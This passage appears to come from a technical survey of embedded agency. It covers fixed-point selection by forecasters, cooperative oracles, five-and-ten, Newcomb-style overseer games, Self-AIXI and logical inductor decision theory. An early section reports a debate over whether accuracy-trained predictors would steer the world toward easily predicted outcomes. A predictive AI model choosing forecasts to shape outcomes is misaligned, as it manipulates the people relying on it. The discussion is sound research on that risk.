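Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also study methods that don't reward a forecaster for changing the outcome. In one, the forecaster treats the latest actual probability as fixed, announces the best forecast for it, and repeats. If the first announcement is 0.5, the bank's actual chance is 0.476, and repeating the process lowers the forecast to 0.1. If it is 0.7, the actual chance is 0.718, and the forecast rises to 0.9. The final forecast is accurate, but the starting point determines which fixed point the process reaches. They also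 find that a prediction market's forecasts are close to fixed points if each trader has little weight.

### Does selecting a fixed point amount to having a goal?

AI safety researchers have argued about whether a predictor pursues a goal when it selects among fixed points. One side holds that training for accuracy favours predictors that choose the fixed point with the best score. Such a predictor would steer the world towards outcomes that are easy to predict, even though nobody asked it to.

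The other side replies that a procedure can find a fixed point without looking for the best one. Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above 0.3. If the answer is yes, it returns 1 with probability 0.9; otherwise it returns 0. Its probability of returning 1 can consistently be 0, 0.3 or 0.9, and accurate forecasts have average log losses of 0, 0.88 and 0.47 bits respectively. Suppose the oracle starts by answering yes half the time. The program then returns 1 in 45% of runs, so the correct answer is yes, and we move the oracle 1% of the way towards always answering yes. Repeating this adjustment leads to 0.9, although the solution at 0 has a lower loss. If the oracle starts by answering yes less than a third of the time, the same procedure leads to 0.

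Defenders of the first view answer that training acts on the whole predictor, including whatever method it uses to find fixed points, and so would favour methods that return fixed points with good scores. Their opponents doubt this, because a neural network trained on the example above could follow the same path to 0.9.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether training gives a predictor credit for the effects of its forecasts. If it does, the analysis of Oesterheld and colleagues applies, and the predictor has a reason to prefer some futures. If each update treats the observed outcomes as given, the predictor has no such reason. Even then, a developer's choice among trained predictors can favour predictable outcomes. A developer who trained ten predictors from different starting points and kept the one with the lowest loss would tend to keep one that had reached an easily predicted fixed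 point.

### Oracles that select good outcomes

If something has to select a fixed point, it could select one that is good for the players. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) proposes choosing among reflective oracles by Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. In the approval case with the payoffs above, this selects (1, 1), where both parties get 3.

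Garrabrant's main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does. Every probability from 0 to 1 is then a fixed point. If cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, both players' payoffs equal this common probability, so certain cooperation is the best fixed point for both. The rule cannot override what the programs do, so two players that always defect would still defect.

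A later post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series turns this into a bargaining method. Each player specifies a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. These sets must come from response rules that satisfy the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, so at least one outcome is guaranteed to be in every player's set. The method then selects a Pareto-optimal outcome from those that all players accept.

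Suppose each player thinks it should get 1.1 while the other gets 0.8. Each will let the other have at most 0.8, and it lowers that limit by 0.1 for every unit its own payoff falls below 1.1. The best outcome that both accept gives each a payoff u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), or about 0.77. Because their ideas of fairness are incompatible, each gets 0.23 less than under full cooperation, but still much more than the 0 from mutual defection.

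The rule does not always select a single outcome, and when several remain, the method picks one arbitrarily. For example, suppose the first player always cooperates and the second accepts anything that doesn't exploit it. Then every probability of cooperation by the second player is Pareto optimal, since raising it helps the first player and hurts the second.

Spectators cause a different problem. If a spectator wants both prisoners to defect, every change that helps the prisoners hurts the spectator, so every outcome may be Pareto optimal. Another post in the *Cooperative Oracles* series addresses this by tracking which programs depend on which. The prisoners' programs never query the oracle about the spectator, so the spectator's preferences don't count when the oracle settles their game. A commenter objects that this fix fails if the spectator must give a tiny benefit to one of the prisoners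 and can choose which. Everyone's payoff then depends on everyone else, and the spectator's preferences count fully again. The reply concedes this and calls for a better definition of dependence.

The theory has other gaps. With infinitely many players, there may be no optimum of this kind, only a limit of such optima. *Strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* (2018) discusses a theorem that links good fixed points of a game to complete reflective oracles. The theorem requires every strategy to change continuously with the other players' probabilities, but a best response in Matching Pennies jumps between heads and tails when the other player's probability of heads crosses 1/2.

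The post also shows why this condition is hard to drop. Suppose one player tosses a fair coin, and the other asks the oracle twice whether the chance of heads is above 1/2. The second player makes move 1 after two yeses, move 2 after a yes and then a no, and move 3 if the first answer is no. An oracle that answers yes half the time gives these moves probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. An oracle that always answers yes gives move 1 every time. The average of the two distributions is 62.5%, 12.5% and 25%, but no oracle produces it. Kakutani's theorem requires the set of possible responses to be convex, and here it is not.

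For finite games, *Distributed Cooperation* reports a procedure that produces a Pareto-optimal equilibrium of the kind a cooperative oracle would give. Garrabrant stopped writing the original series when a coauthor began turning it into a formal paper. Asked about the paper years later, Garrabrant pointed to a coauthor's post and had no plans to return to the subject.

### What could justify a selection rule

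An agent that only wants to know what it can count on has good reason to use the worst fixed point, since it then doesn't need to know which solution will occur or agree with anyone about how to select it. Using the worst fixed point works poorly for two parties who want to act together, because each may prepare for a different outcome.

To coordinate, both parties must be able to work out the same solution from what they both know. Pareto optimality meets this condition in the approval case if each party knows the other's payoffs. It doesn't select a single solution when two friends would rather meet than not but prefer different cafés, because meeting at either café is Pareto optimal. Proof search doesn't use payoffs, but the parties must be able to read each other's code and must have agreed, at least implicitly, on which action requires proof. A shared history or convention can also settle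 the choice, as when a convention about which driver swerves selects one of the equilibria in Chicken.

A public forecaster has a harder choice, because announcing any of the consistent forecasts helps make it come true. If the rule for choosing among them ignores how good the outcomes are, the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as the starting point, but a rule that considers the outcomes gives the forecaster influence over what happens. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using such a forecaster only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

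Sometimes people can ensure that there is only one solution by making their reactions less abrupt. If any change in the forecast moves the actual probabilities by at most a fixed fraction of that change, and the fraction is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees exactly one fixed point. In the approval case, let a and d be the predicted probabilities that the overseer approves and the agent defers. Suppose the overseer actually approves with probability 0.4 + d/2 and the agent defers with probability 0.4 + a/2, both capped at 1. The only consistent prediction is then a = d = 0.8. The parties no longer need a selection rule, but they lose the certainty of (1, 1). If they randomise independently, they both say yes only 64% of the time.

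## Whether consistent self-prediction leads to good decisions

An agent may act badly even when it and its overseer have only one consistent prediction and both know it. A fixed point specifies what the agent will do, but a good decision also depends on what would follow from the actions it will not take. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. An agent that always takes the $5, and correctly predicts that it will, has a consistent belief about itself but gets $5 less than it could have each time.

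### Judging actions the agent will not take

A common way to evaluate an action is to calculate the expected payoff conditional on taking it. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A. If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, taking the $5 has probability 0, and calculating the expected payoff of taking it requires dividing by zero.

Proofs lead to a different problem. Suppose the agent knows its own program and searches for a proof that the $5 bill leads to a better result than the $10 bill. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". Löb's theorem implies that an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5:

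1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The proof system can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

The agent therefore finds a valid proof that the $10 bill is worthless. It never takes that bill, so experience never corrects it.

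Adding a little uncertainty prevents the division by zero, but the resulting estimates may be absurd. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would probably also do harmful things. An agent that goes left because it associates the right path with this damage has learned nothing about the path itself.

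*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes separating beliefs about what would happen from ordinary conditional beliefs. An agent could then prove that taking the $10 implies getting $0 and still expect to gain by taking it, which blocks step 1. Under this proposal, the beliefs about what would happen need only meet a few coherence conditions, so they may be inaccurate.

### Causal and evidential choice

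A causal agent, such as the one Fallenstein and colleagues built with a reflective oracle, needs a model of what each action causes. An evidential agent has no such model, so it treats its action as evidence about the world and chooses the action that would lead it to expect the best outcome.

Causal and evidential agents can choose differently when someone has predicted their choice. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, a predictor rewards people whom it expects to turn down a smaller sum. In a version with our two bills, the overseer predicts the agent's choice in advance and adds $100 if it predicted the $5. A causal agent takes the $10 because it reasons that the bonus is already settled, so the $10 leaves it $5 better off either way. If the overseer is right with probability r, an evidential agent expects 5 + 100r dollars from taking the $5 and 10 + 100(1 − r)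 dollars from taking the $10, so it takes the $5 if r is above 0.525. With a perfect overseer, the evidential agent gets $105 and the causal agent gets $10.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* distinguishes evidential from causal learning agents by their Bayesian updating. An evidential agent updates its beliefs about the world on both its actions and its observations, while a causal agent updates only on its observations. The evidential calculation requires every action to have a positive probability, a condition the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. An agent meets this condition if its hypotheses include one in which everything happens at random.

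### Predicting one's own policy instead of planning

AIXI chooses each action by searching through everything it could do and observe afterwards. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own later actions instead. Self-AIXI has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. For each available action, it estimates the total reward from taking that action now and then behaving as its mixture over policies predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

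The agent estimates that this action is at least as good as the average of the actions the mixture predicted. The action then becomes evidence about the agent's policy, so the mixture learns to predict better choices. Suppose a reward of 1 requires two correct moves in a row, and the mixture initially assigns the correct second move a probability of 1/2. The agent then values a correct first move at 1/2. Once the mixture has learned that the agent always gets the second move right, that value rises to 1, even though the agent has never planned two moves ahead.

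Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's hypotheses about its own policy include the true one. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", concerns how much reward the agent would lose by following its predicted policy instead of the best one. The expected loss after the worst possible next action must not be much larger than after the action the agent takes. If each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, the first loss must be less than about 1.11 times the second. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

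Catt and colleagues did not construct a set of policies that meets the first assumption. Wyeth and colleagues build one from all the policies that programs can carry out with a reflective oracle, including a version of Self-AIXI's own. Sharing an oracle is easier to justify here than between players, because a single agent uses it to model both itself and its environment. Wyeth and colleagues also correct a formula that does not update on the latest action and would have made Self-AIXI a causal agent. They leave the second assumption unchanged and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

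### An agent that does not trust itself

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies self-reflective AIXI, which uses a single distribution over the whole sequence of actions and observations. A reflective oracle ensures that the agent's own behaviour is among its hypotheses. Like Self-AIXI, self-reflective AIXI optimises only its next action and predicts the rest.

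One reason for an agent to predict its later actions is that it may not control them. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly, because it plans its actions without predicting them. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that entering such a room leads to misbehaviour, and stay out.

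Wyeth distinguishes two kinds of corruption. In one, the agent's choice has no effect on what it does, so any choice is trivially best. In the other, a different action has a small, uniform chance of replacing the chosen one, and the agent picks the best action given this chance. But if something always swaps two actions, the agent still selects the one it wants and gets the other. Wyeth also assumes, in the basic convergence argument, that corruption gives every action some fixed chance of occurring, and acknowledges that this lets the agent explore without choosing to.

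An example called "sink or swim" shows the drawback of predicting later actions. An agent wants to move from one island to another and can easily swim there, but after jumping into the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. The agent jumps only if it assigns a probability above 1/2 to swimming. If it did jump, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim. But an agent that starts with a lower probability never jumps, so it never learns that it would swim. The sensible off-policy condition excludes such cases, since this agent expects to lose far more by following its predicted policy after a jump than after staying. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion".

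An agent that planned the whole route in advance would jump, but it would also assume that it controls all its later actions, as AIXI does in the radioactive rooms.

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one. The proposed theorem stated that, in an environment without randomness, the agent acts almost optimally if it is nearly certain of the hypothesis that combines the true environment with the agent's actual policy. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the proof assumes that the agent accurately estimates the value of actions its policy never takes, and the agent can underestimate them.

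The sink or swim example shows how this happens. Suppose the agent always stays and gives a probability of 99.9% to the correct hypothesis about itself and the island. Under that hypothesis it never jumps, so conditioning on jumping rules the hypothesis out, and the agent's estimate of what would happen if it jumped comes entirely from the remaining 0.1% of its beliefs. If those predict that it will sink, it stays. Wyeth doubts that the result is true as stated, but thinks it might be repaired with cooperative oracles, which select among consistent predictions by how good they are for the players.

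### Agents that recognise copies of themselves

Updating on one's own actions matters most when the environment contains similar agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. With Critch's payoffs from earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A causal agent defects, because defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does.

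Suppose an evidential agent gives probability w to its opponent being a copy of itself, and its own choice does not change w. If the opponent is not a copy, the agent expects it to cooperate with probability q, whatever the agent does.

- Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2w + 2(1 − w)q.
- Defecting has an expected payoff of 1 + 2(1 − w)q.

The agent therefore cooperates if w is above 1/2, whatever q is. Two such agents that recognise each other as copies get 2 each, and two causal agents get 1 each.

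*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends this reasoning to agents that are only partly similar, for instance because they share a base model or found similar solutions to similar problems. An agent can use such similarities without reading the other agent's code. A prior that favours short descriptions already gives them more weight, because two agents that share routines take less space to describe together than two unrelated ones. The paper proves that such a prior always makes the agent's policy carry some information about its environment, but the connection may be too weak to change a decision. In the example, a w of 0.1 would make the agent's cooperation evidence of its opponent's, but the agent would still defect.

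The paper also defines two alternatives to the Nash equilibrium. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given the true similarities between the agents. A subjective embedded equilibrium instead uses each agent's beliefs about those similarities. The paper proves that embedded agents whose hypotheses include the truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, and that they approach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. As with the failure in sink or swim, this is because learning corrects an agent's beliefs about what happens but may leave it with false beliefs about actions it never tries.

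Because Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment, it does not treat its own cooperation as evidence about which opponent it faces. Wyeth finds that it can still learn from repeated play that its opponent's moves match its own, because with a reflective oracle the separate and joint distributions agree up to a constant factor. In a single game, Self-AIXI has no such experience to learn from, and its action may depend on the constant factor.

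### Environments that respond to what an agent would do

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding or penalising its actions. An overseer that predicts the agent can also reward it for what it would do in situations it never faces. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) studies this with extended environments, which can run a copy of the agent on any history, real or imagined, and base rewards on what the copy does.

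One of their environments, Tempting Button, shows the agent a button on 25% of turns. The agent's reward is +1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. On the other turns, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent to find out whether it would have pushed a button, and the reward is −1 if so and +1 if not. An agent that pushes every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, while one that never does averages +0.5. Yet each time the agent sees a button, pushing it earns 2 more than not pushing it and has no later consequences.

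Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning agents for 100,000 steps, with five random seeds each. Q-learning and DQN learn the value of each action, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly. All four averaged a negative reward. If an agent pushed real and imagined buttons equally often, PPO's average of −0.24 would correspond to pushing about 74% of them, and A2C's −0.50 to pushing nearly all. The agents learned to push from the rewards for their actions, and nothing linked the penalties on other turns to pushing.

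Alexander and colleagues also tested the agents on 25 extended environments and on versions of the same environments with all rewards reversed. They added an agent that acts at random and one that follows a simple rule of taking the first action that has never led to a penalty in the current situation. They then modified every agent with a "reality check". A modified agent checks whether the actions in its history are ones it would have taken. If they aren't, it repeats its first action from then on.

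| Agent | Tempting Button, per turn | All environments, original | All environments, with reality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Simple rule | – | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Q-learning | −0.45 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| DQN | −0.47 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| A2C | −0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| PPO | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The reality check never changes what an agent does in practice, because its real history always contains its own actions. It changes only how copies behave in histories that could not have happened, so the improvement is weak evidence of self-knowledge. When copies always repeat one action, an environment that depends on them becomes easier to predict, and an ordinary learner can adapt to it. An environment that penalised this repetition would reverse the benefit, though Alexander and colleagues consider such environments contrived. They attribute the simple rule's high score to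 the library being unsophisticated. The check does not help with Tempting Button, where the imagined history contains only actions the agent did take.

The more general mathematical result is that two agents can behave identically in every history that could actually occur and still get different rewards in an extended environment. So correctly predicting its own actual behaviour is not always enough for an agent to know what an overseer will reward.

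### Decisions with logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues note that their logical induction algorithm does not make decisions, so using it for choice requires a separate rule. The obvious one is evidential and takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to the inductor's conditional prices. In the five-and-ten problem this rule can fail forever, as Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, shows:

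1. Start with a logical inductor in which one trader has most of the wealth.
2. The trader bets that the agent gets $5 if it takes the $5, and $0 if it takes the $10. Each bet is void if the agent does not take the action it concerns.
3. The trader's wealth sets the prices, so the agent takes the $5.
4. The first bet was accurate and the second is void. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day.

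The estimate for the untried action therefore stays too low, and the market still meets the logical induction criterion. Eisenstat notes in the discussion under the post that the example no longer works if the inductor assigns probability 1 to everything already proved and respects the rules of propositional logic, because the value of the $10 bill is easy to prove. But the agent may face decisions whose consequences it cannot prove, and the example is meant to illustrate those.

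Garrabrant considers forcing the agent to explore. If the market assigns an action a probability below some small ε, the agent takes that action. The agent then learns the value of the $10 bill and takes the bill on all but a fraction ε of days. With ε at 0.01, however, it takes what it considers the wrong action about once in a hundred decisions, which could be disastrous if some actions are dangerous.

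Exploration can also lead an agent to learn a bad policy. *Embedded Agency* describes someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not predict a random theft, which could then be profitable, but would reject an applicant who is the kind of person who steals. Garrabrant finds the same effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The agent benefits from random defections because the opponent cannot foresee them, so it learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to expect this, but the agent never connects the change to its own choices.

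Later proposals have not settled the question. *An environment for studying counterfactuals* discusses basing exploration on an early stage of the inductor, so that a predictor can foresee the exploration. Later stages can then rule out certain actions, and the original problem returns. Benson-Tilsen describes a scheme for training inductors to predict the results of untaken actions, but expects it to produce spurious estimates. Questions also remain about the basic performance of another candidate, described in *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*.

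### Facing an accurate overseer

These approaches all behave differently in the bonus game with the two bills. Suppose first that the overseer predicts by running the agent's program. If the agent evaluates each bill by running the overseer, the two simulate each other forever and the least fixed point is ⊥. A causal agent can avoid this by leaving the bonus out of the comparison, since the bonus is the same for both bills. It then takes the $10, and the overseer correctly predicts this and adds nothing.

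Finite simulation can also lead to the larger payoff. The agent can calculate what a program that always takes the $5 would receive if it replaced the agent everywhere, including inside the overseer. That program stops at once, so the overseer can predict it in finitely many steps, and it would receive $105. A program that always takes the $10 would receive $10. The agent therefore takes the $5, and because its calculation ends, the overseer can run it and predict the choice correctly.

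Alexander and colleagues likewise conclude that writing Newcomb's problem as an extended environment makes it clear that the best strategy is to give up the smaller sum. *Embedded Agency* cautions that this is a view from outside the world. A designer who can substitute one agent for another has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, whereas an agent inside the world has to discover which parts of the overseer depend on its own program.

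A reflective oracle makes the predictions consistent but does not determine how the agent uses them. The causal agent of Fallenstein and colleagues takes the $10 whatever the oracle predicts. An evidential agent takes the $5 if it considers the overseer accurate and does not yet know the prediction. If it can first learn the prediction from the oracle, its choice gives it no further evidence about the bonus, so it also takes the $10. An evidential agent that has always taken the $10 may also expect that taking the $5 would bring no bonus, and never test that expectation.

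For logical inductors with exploration, the result depends on what the overseer can foresee. In Garrabrant's version, the overseer has the same beliefs as the agent and pays $100 times the probability that the agent takes the $5. This payment stays the same when the agent explores by taking the other bill, so the $10 always appears to be worth $5 more. With ε at 0.01, the agent earns about $11 a day, although it would earn about $104 by almost always taking the $5. A more powerful overseer that foresees exploration would pay the bonus whenever the agent explored the $5, so the agent could learn to take the $5.

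The agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* does not estimate the results of actions it doesn't take. Each hypothesis recommends an action and predicts its reward. If a hypothesis predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent may keep rejecting it only if repeated tests show that the actual rewards fall short of its predictions. The agent's own estimates must also not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. In one test case, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 1/2 and an option that yields 1 if the agent's program rejects it and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the value of both options would contradict itself, because it would always prefer the one it had not chosen. An agent that meets both requirements learns to take the 1/2, because the other option yields nothing whenever the agent takes it.

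In the bonus game, the hypothesis "take the $5 and receive $105" proves correct in every test if the overseer foresees the tests. The agent must therefore come to average at least $105, which it can do only by almost always taking the $5. Under the theory, such agents can also learn to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they aren't guaranteed to.

| Approach | Bill taken | Payoff with an accurate overseer |
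|---|---|---|
| Least fixed point, agent and overseer simulate each other | None | None |
| Finite simulation of replacement programs | $5 | $105 |
| Reflective oracle, causal agent | $10 | $10 |
| Reflective oracle, evidential agent that trusts the overseer's accuracy and does not know its prediction | $5 | $105 |
| Logical inductor with 1% exploration that the overseer cannot foresee | Almost always $10 | About $11 |
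| Bounded inductive agent whose tests the overseer foresees | Almost always $5 | Approaches $105 on average |

Garrabrant's second obstacle is harder, because the overseer rewards what the agent would have done if it had learned something else. Suppose the agent sees a fair coin land before it chooses a bill. The overseer has not seen the coin but is otherwise an excellent predictor. After heads, the overseer adds $100 if it predicts that the agent would have taken the $5 after tails. After tails there is no bonus, so the agent takes the $10. After heads the agent can no longer affect what it would have done after tails, so it also takes the $10. It averages $10, whereas taking the $5 after tails and the $10 after heads would average $57.50.

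An agent that could commit before the toss would choose the second policy. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows whichever policy was best according to its earlier beliefs, which works if those beliefs covered every possibility. A logical inductor has no such prior, because it set its early prices before doing the relevant calculations. In 2017, Garrabrant knew of no way to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction. In 2025, Wyeth was still not satisfied with the existing versions of updateless decision theory and expected a proper one to be hard to find.
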